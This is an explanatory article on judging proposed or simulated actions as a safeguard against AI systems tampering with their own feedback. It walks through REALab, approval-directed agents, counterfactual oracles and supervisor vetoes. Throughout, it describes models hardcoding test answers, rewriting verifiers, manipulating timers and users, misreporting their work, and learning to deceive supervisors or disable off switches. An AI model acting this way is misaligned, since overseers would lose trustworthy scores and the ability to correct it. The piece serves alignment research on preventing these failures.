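# Evaluating hypothetical actions instead of executed ones as an oversight strategy

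## How an agent's actions can change the feedback it is trained on

Evaluating hypothetical actions is a strategy for overseeing AI systems that learn from feedback. In ordinary training, an overseer (a person, a group of people or another model) judges an action after the system has carried it out, often with the results in view, and the system is trained on that judgement. Under this strategy, the overseer judges an action that the system has only proposed or carried out in a simulation, or scores an action before any results come in. This is meant to stop the system from raising its score by interfering with the scoring. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) bases its version on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which choose actions according to what an overseer would approve of.

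This problem comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trying actions and receiving scores for them.

### Learning from scores

One example of an *agent* is a program that buys supplies for an office. At any moment, the world around it is in some *state*, which includes the stock on the shelves, the suppliers' prices, the unread requests, and the mood of the staff. The agent picks an *action*, such as ordering paper, according to its *policy*, the rule that gives each available action a probability in each state. The state then changes, partly because of the action and partly by chance, and the agent receives a number called the *reward*. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes the reward function, the rule that produces this number, as essentially the definition of the task.

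Training usually aims to maximize the *return*, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards, because a single reward is a poor guide to a long task. Later rewards normally count for less, because each is multiplied by a *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps late adds 7.29 to the return, and with γ at 0 it adds nothing. The *value* of a state is the average return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) points out that a high reward later can therefore outweigh mediocre rewards sooner.

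Many training methods turn scores into behaviour through a *policy gradient*, which amounts to making actions that scored well more likely. In its simplest form, after the agent has taken action a in state s and the return G has come in, the update is

θ ← θ + α · G · ∇ log π(a | s)

θ are the adjustable parameters of the policy π, and α sets the size of the step. The last term is the direction of parameter change that makes a more probable in s. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that a positive return moves the parameters in this direction and a negative return moves them in the opposite one. If two actions both bring positive returns, each is reinforced when the agent tries it, but the one with the larger return is reinforced more. Since the probabilities must add up to one, that action tends to become more probable at the other's expense.

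In that formula, G is whatever number is received, and no term refers to the task itself. The update is therefore the same whether the number reflects good work or a fault in the scoring.

Large language models also learn this way, with a piece of text or a computer command as the action. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes scores that come from reward models fitted to human preferences, verdicts from other AI models, and automatic checks such as unit tests, which are small programs that test whether code works. The paper treats all of these as proxies, simplified stand-ins for an objective that nobody can write down in full.

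### The loop and its weak points

Textbook reinforcement learning assumes that the reward reaches the agent intact. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) calls this the secure feedback assumption. It is reasonable for a simulated game, where the scoring software sits outside the game world, but much less so for an office assistant, whose actions can affect the people who judge it and the computers that store their judgements.

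The loop for the purchasing assistant runs as follows.

| Stage of the loop | What happens | How an action can affect the score there |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | Stock, budgets, files and people are in a new state | Good orders leave the office better supplied, and bad ones leave it worse off |
| The overseer looks | The office manager reads delivery reports and a staff survey | The assistant can falsify a report, or delete a complaint before anyone reads it |
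| The overseer judges | The manager decides how well the assistant did | The assistant can mislead the manager, or shift what the manager wants |
| A score comes back | Software turns the judgement into a number and passes it to training | The assistant can edit the software or the stored number |

Only the top row describes the influence that the designers want. The problem is awkward because this influence reaches the score through the same later stages as the unwanted kinds. Good work has to show up in reports and judgements before it can raise the score.

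Kumar and colleagues formalize this feedback loop. They write the true feedback as δ(s, k), where s is the current state and k is the *query*, meaning whatever the agent submits for a score. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the query is the action the agent has just taken. However, the agent is trained on c(s′, k, δ(s, k)), where c is a "corruption function" and s′ is the state after the action. The agent's action helps determine s′, which in turn helps determine how far the recorded score departs from the true one.

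The same team at DeepMind built a simulated world called REALab to observe this. An agent moves through three-dimensional rooms and collects apples. Two blocks on the floor store the reward as the distance between them along one axis, and the agent can pick them up, so the reward is not protected from its actions. In one task, small apples were worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door was worth 10. An agent that learned from the stored reward in the standard way went straight to the blocks, carried them around and ignored the apples. Moving the blocks changed the stored reward by far more than any apple could. The design also separates temporary from lasting interference, because moving one block corrupts the reading until the next score overwrites it, while moving the other corrupts every reading from then on.

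Lasting changes matter more as AI systems gain access to the software that runs them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) deals with agents that revise their own harness, the code around a model that gives it tools and runs its tests. Each revision starts from the previous version, so a corrupted component can stay in place and the damage can build up.

### Hacking, tampering and manipulation

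The literature uses several overlapping terms for these failures. The broadest is *reward hacking*, in which a system gets a high score without doing the intended task. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), a collection of such cases, describes a model that has to write a program for grouping documents. The test uses known inputs, so the model writes the expected group numbers directly into the code. The checker works as its author built it, but it doesn't check enough to catch this.

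*Feedback tampering* means changing the process that produces or transmits the feedback. In an example from Quan and colleagues, a model working on Countdown, a number puzzle, has access to the file that tests its solution, and it replaces the verification function with one that always reports a pass.

In *manipulation of the overseer*, the agent changes the overseer who gives it feedback. Kumar and colleagues imagine a personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings and encourages the user to become dependent on addictive games. The user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, so the ratings go up. Every rating is sincere, but the user would not have endorsed the assistant's actions beforehand.

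The borders between these categories are not sharp. A chatbot that agrees with whatever opinion its user has expressed is hacking, because it exploits a taste the user already had. If it gradually made the user fonder of agreement, that would be manipulation. Misreporting also counts as manipulation, since it works by changing what the overseer believes. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post that its author calls very tentative, describes checking transcripts that an automatic grader had marked as cheating by Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2. Relying on the model's account of its own solutions, peralice at first attributed the verdicts to bugs in the grader, but the numbers in the code were materially different from the ones the model had reported.

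Definitions of tampering also differ. Quan and colleagues count it as one of six kinds of reward hacking. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish tampering from merely gaming a reward function, and they reserve "feedback tampering" for interference with the feedback that trains or updates that function. The wider sense is more useful here because the question is whether an action changes the process that scores it. An overseer who would be fooled by hardcoded answers in a finished program might also be fooled by them in a proposal, but an edit to the test file earns no reward until somebody executes it.

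Current systems cheat at widely varying rates. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Its November 2026 reports give rates of 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. These headline figures do not separate tampering from other kinds of cheating, but models have tampered with real tests. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists cases reported by the evaluation group METR, including models that manipulated the timer measuring their performance.

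Training can reinforce tampering even if the model has no notion of reward. A policy may tamper by accident, and the update will still make that action more likely. Some models do seem to learn something about the grader, however. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained some copies of each snapshot on invented documents claiming that the grader rewards finishing the task, and other copies on documents claiming that it rewards honesty. The copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise. For a late snapshot, copies trained on the first set of documents broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for copies trained on the second. For an early snapshot, the figures were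 40% and 24%. Breaking a promise is not tampering, but a way to change the grader's output would be highly relevant to a policy this sensitive to what the grader rewards.

### The assistant and the survey

Suppose that one morning the purchasing assistant can either place a sound order or alter the survey used to grade it. The manager's *approval* of an action is a score that reflects both its immediate effect and how useful the manager expects it to be later. The manager's true approval is 1 for placing the order and 0 for altering the survey, but altering the survey adds 10 to every score recorded that day.

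| Action | True approval | Added by the altered survey | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a sound order | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Alter the survey | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Training uses only the last column, so it favours altering the survey, which scores 10 against 1 for the alternative. More generally, Uesato and colleagues prove that when corruption adds an amount fixed by the state an action leads to, standard reinforcement learning maximises approval plus that amount, and a large enough addition outweighs the approval. They chose this form of corruption partly because it is simple. No method could work under arbitrary corruption, because every score could be replaced by the same constant, leaving no information to learn from.

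The manager in this example correctly rates the alteration 0, and the error enters afterwards. The problem arises even without long-range planning, because the alteration's immediate score of 10 beats the 1 for a sound order. Counting later rewards makes it worse. If the assistant makes six choices in the day and the return counts all their rewards in full, six sound orders earn 6, while one alteration followed by five sound orders earns 10 + 5 × 11 = 65. To anyone watching, an assistant that did the latter would look almost as diligent as one that placed six sound orders.

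One remedy is to put the survey out of the assistant's reach. Kumar and colleagues accept that such isolation can work, and they note that robotics laboratories often keep the robot physically apart from the machines that compute its rewards. Isolation is harder when the task itself involves the people or systems that produce the feedback, as it does for an assistant that has to talk to the staff who fill in the survey. Checking the feedback afterwards can also be expensive. In another of their examples, an AI-run trading firm whose profit calculation has been quietly inflated could expose the error by regularly selling everything it owns, but this would cost the firm a lot of money.

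Another remedy is to punish tampering, but tampering can also change the recorded penalty. If the manager lowers the approval for altering the survey from 0 to −5, the recorded score is still 5, because the alteration raises every recorded score, including the penalty. The manager also has to notice the alteration, and Uesato and colleagues warn that a policy may find forms of tampering that its evaluator cannot detect. Automatic detectors help partly. The four strongest models that Quan and colleagues compared by category were right 98 to 100% of the time on reward tampering, but only 54 to 72% on manipulation of the surrounding test environment, a category with at most 43 examples.

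Judging hypothetical actions is meant to stop an action's effects from influencing its own score. The assistant may still be able to alter the survey, but doing so can no longer raise the score that training gives to that action.

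## What it means to judge an action that has no effect on the world

A hypothetical action can still affect the world, because most proposals eventually lead to some action and judging a proposal is itself an event in the world. An action is hypothetical in the sense used here if those effects cannot change its own score.

### A test for hypothetical judgement

A judgement of an action is hypothetical if the action's effects on the world cannot change the score that training gives it. For example, an agent in a given situation might choose to order paper, and the overseer might see the text of the order. For the same situation and the same text, the order could go through smoothly, empty the budget, or crash the computer that holds the survey. If the judgement is hypothetical, the score must be the same in every case. A judgement can meet this condition even if the agent later carries out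 the action.

In the notation used for REALab, the recorded score is c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). The test amounts to holding the state s and the query k fixed, changing the later state s′, and checking whether the score changes.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) uses a formal version of this idea, based on a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to control some part of the world only if a chain of arrows runs from its action, through that part, to its reward. The paper proposes training agents only on effects that don't pass through "delicate" parts of the world, such as a user's political beliefs. Hypothetical judgement is an extreme case, since it removes every chain from action to reward except the one that runs through the overseer's reading of the description.

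Cutting a chain removes a reason to interfere, but the agent can still interfere by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate part to be "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. They compare it to a puzzle box, which opens under pressure in the right spots but not under random fumbling. Hypothetical judgement would not protect the office survey if any careless clean-up of files would corrupt it.

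### Four arrangements

The purchasing assistant's manager could judge its work in four ways.

| Arrangement | What happens | Can the action's effects change its own score? |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement with the results in view | The assistant places an order, and the manager reads the delivery reports before scoring it | Yes, through everything the manager sees |
| Judgement without the results | The assistant places an order, and the manager then scores it from its text alone | Yes, if the action has changed the manager or the scoring software |
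| Judgement before execution | The manager scores a proposed order, and the assistant then places it | No, as long as the assistant cannot reach the stored score |
| Judgement without execution | The manager scores a proposed order that nobody places | No |

Hiding an action's results from the manager is not enough, because the action can still change the recorded rating. The altered survey recorded a 10 even though the manager rated the alteration 0. The action can also influence the manager directly. If an assistant spends the morning sending the manager flattering messages, the manager may judge its log more kindly, even without looking at what the messages achieved.

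Uesato and colleagues tested a version of this in REALab. They trained agents on scores that depended on the current state and the chosen action, not the result. The agents optimized only the immediate score, but that score still passed through the movable blocks after they acted. Two such agents tampered in 26% and 18% of episodes, compared with 78% for the standard agent. An agent trained on rewards that the blocks could not affect disturbed them in 6%, presumably by accident. The two agents judged without results mostly collected apples as intended, but when a block lay on their path, they threw it to raise the score and then went back to the apples. Uesato and colleagues attribute the improvement over the standard agent to short-sighted training, which gave the agents no reason to seek out blocks.

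Recording devices are vulnerable in the same way. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a DeepMind paper on short-sighted training, includes a small grid world where an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent trained on long-run reward blocked the camera's view with one box and then collected the reward twice.

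Judging an action before it is executed prevents that action from influencing its own score. Uesato and colleagues describe an agent that sends its supervisor a text description of each action and waits for a score before acting. They call this impractical, and their own method, decoupled approval, avoids the wait by scoring a separately chosen action. Scoring first also doesn't protect the scores of later actions, because once the assistant has altered the survey used for scoring, every later proposal is scored with the altered version.

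Judging actions without executing them avoids that problem too, but an assistant that never places an order is of little use. The overseer also has to work out what would have happened, and Uesato and colleagues expect this to make feedback harder to give.

### Some hard cases

A chess engine scores a move by searching through positions that could follow it. If training uses this score, the judgement is hypothetical, even though it is entirely about consequences, because the opponent's actual reply doesn't affect it. This remains true if the engine analyses the game a week later, since moving a bishop cannot alter the engine. Timing therefore matters less than whether the move's actual effects can influence the score. They could if the program choosing the moves had access to the engine's files, or if the score were based on who won the game.

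Suppose a user asks a chatbot how to fix a leaking tap and rates the answer immediately. The rating can't reflect what the advice later does to the plumbing, so in that respect the user is judging a hypothetical action. If the user tries the repair first, the rating can reflect the result, and the action is no longer hypothetical. In both cases, the user has to read the answer to judge it, so the answer's effect on the user can't be separated from the judgement, and it can still earn a good rating by persuasion. If training credits a whole conversation with the final rating, an early message that flattered the user also gets credit for its effect on the rater.

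Running code in a sandbox, which keeps it from affecting the rest of the computer, looks like an action without effects, but the score usually depends on what happens when the code runs. In another experiment in *MONA*, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A language model read the tests and scored them for correctness, while the program's score depended on how many of those tests it passed. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, so that bad programs could pass. Only the judgement of the tests was hypothetical, since it came from reading them. The program was judged by running it against tests that the model had already made easier to pass, and a sandbox would not prevent that.

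Some coding agents ask the user for permission before they run a command. If training used the user's reply as the score, the action would be judged before execution, and the command could not change a reply already given. But the prompt might show only the name of a script that the agent wrote earlier, in which case the user would be approving a poor description of the command. An approved command might also change the settings that determine which later commands need permission. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar example of a website that makes users type "Delete my_repo" before it deletes their code. This prevents accidents but does not stop somebody who wants the code gone. A permission prompt is likewise better at catching mistakes than at restraining an agent trained to get approval.

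### Reading as an event

The chatbot case is a small version of a problem that *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes for much more capable systems. The paper considers an "oracle", an AI system that can only answer questions. Even if the oracle is perfectly confined, people read its answers and act on them, so it can influence the world by choosing what to write.

Their "counterfactual oracle" earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads. Occasionally, at random, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens and scores the prediction. Otherwise the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people read the answer afterwards. The reward is

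R = I · S(F, o)

The answer is o, I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 if not, and F is the quantity being predicted, such as a company's profit. S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)², whose average is highest when o equals the expected value of F. Only the erased cases count, so the best answer is the expected value of F given that nobody reads the prediction.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody saw the prediction, a company earned its base profit. If the prediction was public, the company earned 70% of its base profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company with a base profit of 6 and a public prediction of 6 would earn 7.8. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its public predictions would do best by predicting 10.5, because the profit would then match the prediction (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).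 The counterfactual oracle had no incentive to do this. Its error fell to zero when its predictions went unread but not when they were public, because public predictions changed the profits.

Even when an answer is erased, an automatic system still reads it to score it. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the answer cannot manipulate this system. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because an action has to reach whatever scores it. Every judged action therefore has some effect on the world, and hypothetical judgement can at best ensure that the action influences its score only through the scoring system's reading of it.

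### When a supervisor replaces the chosen action

When an overseer vetoes a proposed action, something else usually has to happen instead. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, study this with a *modified-action Markov decision process*. It adds to the usual model of states, actions and rewards a function P(a | π, s), which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent's policy is π. Without a supervisor, this equals the policy's probability π(a | s). A supervisor who blocks an action sets its probability to zero and makes others more likely. The function can depend on the whole policy, so the supervisor may also react to what the agent would do in other states.

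Whether an agent learns to work around the supervisor depends on how its learning algorithm assigns credit. *Q-learning* keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from each action in each state. After a step with reward R, it moves the estimate for the executed action towards

R + γ · (highest estimate in the next state)

When the supervisor replaces the agent's choice, Q-learning updates its value estimate for the replacement and leaves the estimate for the vetoed proposal unchanged. The future reward in that update is also calculated as if the agent will be free to take its best action at the next step. The calculation therefore doesn't account for the supervisor, and Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the policy that would be best without any supervisor. The proof requires the agent to keep executing every action in every state, so it does not cover an action that the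 supervisor always blocks.

*Sarsa* is a related algorithm that uses the estimate for one particular next action instead of the highest estimate. "Virtual Sarsa" draws this action from the agent's own policy and again ignores the supervisor. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action executed after any replacement, so expected vetoes lower the value of the states where they happen. The agent learns to avoid those states, but it still ignores a veto of its current action. *Evolution strategies* try out whole policies and favour those with higher total rewards, so they can learn any behaviour that avoids replacements that reduce reward, in the current step or later.

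Langlois and Everitt tested all four algorithms in a small environment where an agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one. In the simulation, completing the task honestly earns 0 and exploiting a flaw earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. If the agent chooses reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If it would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor replaces its real action with an abort, which earns −3. The results were the same in all 100 training runs. The table also includes results from two grid worlds, one with an off switch that the agent can disable and one with whisky, which earns a small reward but makes later actions largely random.

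| Algorithm | Simulated and real tasks | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Chooses reality, tries to exploit both tasks and is caught | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Chooses reality, tries to exploit both tasks and is caught | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Chooses the simulation and exploits it | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Chooses reality, behaves honestly in the simulation and exploits the real task | Yes | No |

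Evolution strategies received the highest rewards by deceiving the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious. However, these algorithms also ignore action replacements that the agent should take into account, such as those caused by whisky.

Q-learning would avoid the whisky if it credited the action the agent chose instead of the one executed. The agent would then learn about the replacement of its actions as it learns about any other effect of its choices. The same change would make it learn about a supervisor's vetoes.

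In the purchasing assistant example, suppose the manager catches nine out of ten attempts to alter the survey and replaces each with a sound order, which scores 1. When an attempt succeeds, the recorded score is 10.

- **Credit for the executed action:** Altering the survey scores 10 whenever it happens, and ordering scores 1. The assistant keeps proposing the alteration, and the vetoes teach it nothing.
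- **Credit for the proposal:** Proposing the alteration earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 on average, which still beats 1.
- **Credit for the proposal, with a penalty of 2 per veto:** The average falls to 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 10 = 0.1, so the assistant learns to place sound orders. But if it finds a way to get caught only half the time, the average rises to 4.5, and training favours evasion.

In each of these cases, the recorded score depends on what was executed, so none is hypothetical judgement. If training used only the manager's verdict on the proposal, made before execution, proposing the alteration would score 0 no matter how often the alteration got through.

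Engineers who build safety layers for robots face the same choice, usually with performance in mind. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared the options on a simulated quadrotor, averaging over five learning algorithms. Crediting the proposed action and penalizing each replacement gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions. The safety layer in that study is a mathematical check on physical states, though, and a human supervisor is easier to fool. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes a design that credits the executed action instead. Its agent never has to learn to avoid unsafe proposals, so the safety layer has to stay on after training.

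Learning to avoid vetoes can also go wrong without any deception. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid these stops learned to stay away from the ground, so it never landed. A veto rules out one action without ranking the others, but an overseer who scores every proposal can also score hovering lower than a careful descent.

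## Approval-directed agents and questions asked at random

A busy agent makes far more choices than an overseer could score one by one. In *Approval directed agents* (2014), an essay reproduced on the website Arbital, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described an alternative in which an agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that its overseer, Hugh, would give each available action if he considered it at length. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

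Arthur acts on predictions of Hugh's ratings, so Hugh doesn't need to be present and one person can oversee many agents. Arthur can also predict how Hugh would rate an action if he had a team of assistants, the benefit of hindsight, or hours to think about a choice that Arthur makes in a second. If Arthur had a system that answered questions in ordinary language, it could ask what rating from 0 to 1 Hugh would give an action if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. It would repeat the question for every action and choose the one with the highest rating. Christiano presented this as an easy hypothetical case. Language models can now answer such questions, although their answers may not match Hugh's.

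Christiano contrasts this with goal-directed agents, which choose actions to bring about an outcome. If the purchasing assistant's goal is a high survey score, it has a reason to alter the survey. An approval-directed assistant would instead predict how the manager would rate the alteration. That rating is 0, and the 10 points that the altered survey would add afterwards do not affect it.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, compares this to pride. Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and wants Hugh's praise. Alex might well get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan looks bad to him too. Byrnes takes this as evidence that a capable mind can work this way, at least sometimes, but offers no method for building an AI system that does.

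### Why rate actions instead of outcomes?

Christiano argues that an overseer who judged outcomes directly would have to be able, at least in principle, to evaluate the entire future, while Hugh only has to compare the next steps open to Arthur. Hugh still needs some idea of their consequences, since Christiano wants him to rate actions higher if he expects them to turn out better. But he doesn't have to decide what the ideal future looks like, and he can change his mind before the next choice.

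It is hard to say exactly where this advantage begins. In a later essay on "act-based" agents, which include approval-directed ones, Christiano gives the example of a chess move. A player can have preferences about the move itself, keeping a bishop, winning the game, or living a fulfilling life. Christiano says he does not know at what point along this range it stops being safe to learn preferences imperfectly. He also concedes that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their users, which limits what they can achieve.

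Christiano also expects the overseer and the agent to improve together. A simple agent starts under a simple overseer and can then advise Hugh, help him design a better overseer, or oversee its own successor. An approval-directed agent will look for flaws in its own design if Hugh would want it to, whereas an agent with a mistaken goal might never correct the mistake. Christiano thinks this process will work as long as the early overseers approve of handing oversight to more capable ones and can recognise real improvements.

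Hugh may find it difficult to recognise a real improvement, though. If he mistakes a worse overseer for a better one, the worse one provides the next ratings and may see nothing to correct. More thinking could also change Hugh's values. Christiano worries that somebody who reflected for a very long time, or discovered that he existed only in a thought experiment, might lose interest in the real world. He therefore prefers to predict what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk, and to upgrade the overseer in small steps. Byrnes rejects the algorithms Christiano later developed for these upgrades because he expects them to work poorly, but he still sees promise in approval direction.

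The remaining premise is that mistakes do little harm. According to Christiano, if Hugh is apathetic and only glances at each proposal, Arthur would behave half-heartedly, and people would soon notice. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would be more dangerous, because it would have a reason to hide the problem from anyone who might fix it.

### When the ratings are wrong

Hugh's carelessness makes Arthur dull only if Hugh's mistakes don't favour particular actions. If Hugh rates some actions highly because he doesn't understand them, an agent that searches for the highest rating will tend to find those actions.

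In reply, Christiano proposes making Arthur's internal decisions approval-directed as well. Arthur would perform a calculation because Hugh would approve of performing it, rather than because it helps find a highly rated action. Hugh would presumably disapprove of a search for mistakes in his ratings, so Arthur would never start one. Not every internal decision can be made this way, since a program would need to move data around to predict whether Hugh approves of moving data. At the lowest level, Arthur follows instructions and rules of thumb that somebody chose earlier. Christiano points out that goal-directed programs also do this at their lowest level.

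Producing such an agent through ordinary training is harder. Christiano's follow-up essay, *Concrete approval-directed agents*, observes that trial-and-error learning adjusts a system's internals to whatever produces good output. If an agent's thinking included a search for undiscovered software flaws that would let it seize the rating system, an overseer who could see that search would disapprove. But an overseer who scores only the final action wouldn't see it. The reply therefore needs a training method that evaluates the agent's thoughts, and the essay leaves open whether one exists.

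Deception becomes a risk if the designers specify the wrong overseer. Suppose Arthur predicts the approval of some other intelligent being instead of Hugh's. That being would approve of actions that look reasonable to Hugh, because otherwise Hugh would notice the error and fix it, and the being would lose its influence. Christiano doubts that this would happen by accident, since a faulty description of Hugh is unlikely to pick out another mind as intelligent as he is. He is less confident about agents that learn from a record of past ratings. If Arthur expects an intruder to enter false ratings later, it may act on them in advance, and in the worst case those actions let the intruder in.

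Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, doubts that a predictor of human ratings would generalise safely. In Christiano's account of the objection, the predictor might learn that people approve of whatever maximises expected utility, but get their notion of utility wrong. It could then predict that they would approve of an action that kills them. Christiano answers that this would be a comically bad prediction, because even a vague understanding of people includes knowing that they don't approve of being killed. He argues that the correct interpretation of human preferences lies within a large "crater" of interpretations that are good enough, all of which lead an agent to consult its users and not manipulate them.

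Yudkowsky (2015) replies that a mistake can be obvious to a person without being obvious from the data. For example, suppose a person can look into ten barrels and an AI system cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The system then predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The person finds this absurd, but it was a sensible guess from nine examples.

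Ryan Carey, commenting on Christiano's essay, makes what seems to me the stronger objection.

The crater may protect an agent that samples from the kinds of things people do, but Arthur searches for the action with the highest predicted rating. If the predictor is right about 999,999 actions out of a million and wildly overrates the other one, Arthur picks the overrated action.

In an exchange on Arbital, Christiano treats how hard it is to learn such judgements as an empirical question. But Yudkowsky worries that the answer will come too late, since a simple system might pass its tests only because the test problems resemble its training problems.

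### The bridge

Hugh's ratings can also mislead Arthur when Hugh makes no mistakes. In an example from *Approval directed agents*, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing. Arthur believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0.

Crossing gets a 1 if the bridge is sound, and waiting gets a 1 if it isn't. Arthur therefore expects a rating of 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for waiting, so he crosses. Hugh would never accept a 1% chance of death to save a few minutes, but his ratings record only which action was best, not how much was at stake.

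Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each outcome is, or he can judge the action by what Arthur knew at the time. The numbers below give one example of each.

| How Hugh rates | Crossing, if the bridge holds | Crossing, if it collapses | Waiting, in either case | Expected rating for crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By how good the outcome is | 1 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.99 |
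| By what Arthur knew | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Arthur now waits under either rule. The margin in the top row is thin because a scale from 0 to 1 has to fit both a short delay and a fatal crash. Arthur would cross again if Hugh rated waiting below 0.99. Hugh can avoid this by judging Arthur on what it knew, but he then has to understand what Arthur was thinking and which possibilities it had considered. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

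The example also shows a difficulty with giving the predicted Hugh extra information. Hindsight makes his ratings more accurate, but an agent without that information has to guess how he will rate its actions.

### A human in the counterfactual loop

Arthur needs some evidence about Hugh's ratings, and Christiano's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a way to collect it that takes little human time. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%. It consults a person, who may take hours to answer, only if the coin comes up heads. Whatever the result, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

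At this rate, a fleet of machines making a million decisions a day would generate about ten questions a day. Each could go to a careful expert or even a committee. The essay also discusses putting a whole democracy in the loop, despite "a few practical issues".

The coin gives the prediction a definite meaning, because the system is forecasting the result of an experiment that might take place. That forecast is easier to check than a claim about what an imaginary Hugh would think. If the system can't predict the flip, it can't use the coin to behave well only on the decisions that people review, though a capable agent might be able to identify those decisions in some other way.

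Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the probability to zero. People who never review anything forget how to do it, and the system needs examples to learn from. A sophisticated system would need few examples. If it heard someone say "Please be careful with those boxes", it could work out that they would object to a plan to drop them. A weaker system might need frequent answers, but many similar machines could share them.

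With a strong predictor, every failure is either a wrong prediction or something a human overseer would also have let through. Yudkowsky mostly accepts this but expects wrong predictions at critical moments. Small errors could also add up. Suppose the overseer has a 1% chance of giving a vital instruction, such as "stop", in each round. Silence is the most likely answer every time, so a system that always acts on the most likely answer would never receive that instruction. Over 100 independent rounds, however, a real overseer would have about a 63% chance of giving it at least once. Yudkowsky anticipates the reply that silence becomes a bad prediction by the hundredth round, but thinks a gradual decline over a million rounds would be harder to catch.

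Random questions help with ordinary errors, since the reviewed decisions are a fair sample of all decisions, but they are much less useful against rare disasters. If humans review 0.001% of decisions, they would see a kind of decision that comes up ten times a year about once in 10,000 years.

The person may also answer long after the system has acted. By then, the action may have influenced the answer, so the judgement isn't hypothetical.

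### The challenge game

*Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a design that never executes an action that a human is scoring. One learning system, A, proposes actions, and another, B, can challenge them. Each learns to choose the output that would get the highest immediate score if a human scored it.

1. A proposes an action. With a probability of 99%, the system carries it out and moves on to the next decision.
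2. In the other 1% of cases, B sees the proposal and decides whether to challenge it. If B stays silent, it receives 0, and the system carries out the action.
3. If B challenges, the system notifies a human operator, who has to judge both the proposal and the challenge.
4. The operator can start further agents of the same kind to look for faults in the proposal. These helpers never skip step 2, so B gets a chance to challenge everything they do.
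5. The operator gives A a score of 1 or −1 depending on whether the proposal seems good. B also gets 1 or −1, depending on whether the challenge was appropriate.
6. The system discards the proposal without executing it and asks A for a new one.

B's scoring saves the operator time by discouraging challenges that are probably inappropriate. If B thinks a challenge has probability p of being appropriate, its expected score is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 if it challenges and 0 if it stays silent, so it should challenge only when p is above one half. Out of 10,000 proposals, about 100 reach B, and if B challenges a tenth of them, the operator judges about ten.

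The game trains A but blocks few bad proposals. Even if B would recognise every terrible proposal, the system carries out 99% of them without asking B, so safety depends on A having learned not to make them. Christiano acknowledges that for some problems even a small number of failures is unacceptable.

Because the system discards challenged proposals, their effects can't change their scores. The actions it does carry out can still affect later scores. Uesato and colleagues built on this separation between acting and asking for feedback in their decoupled algorithms.

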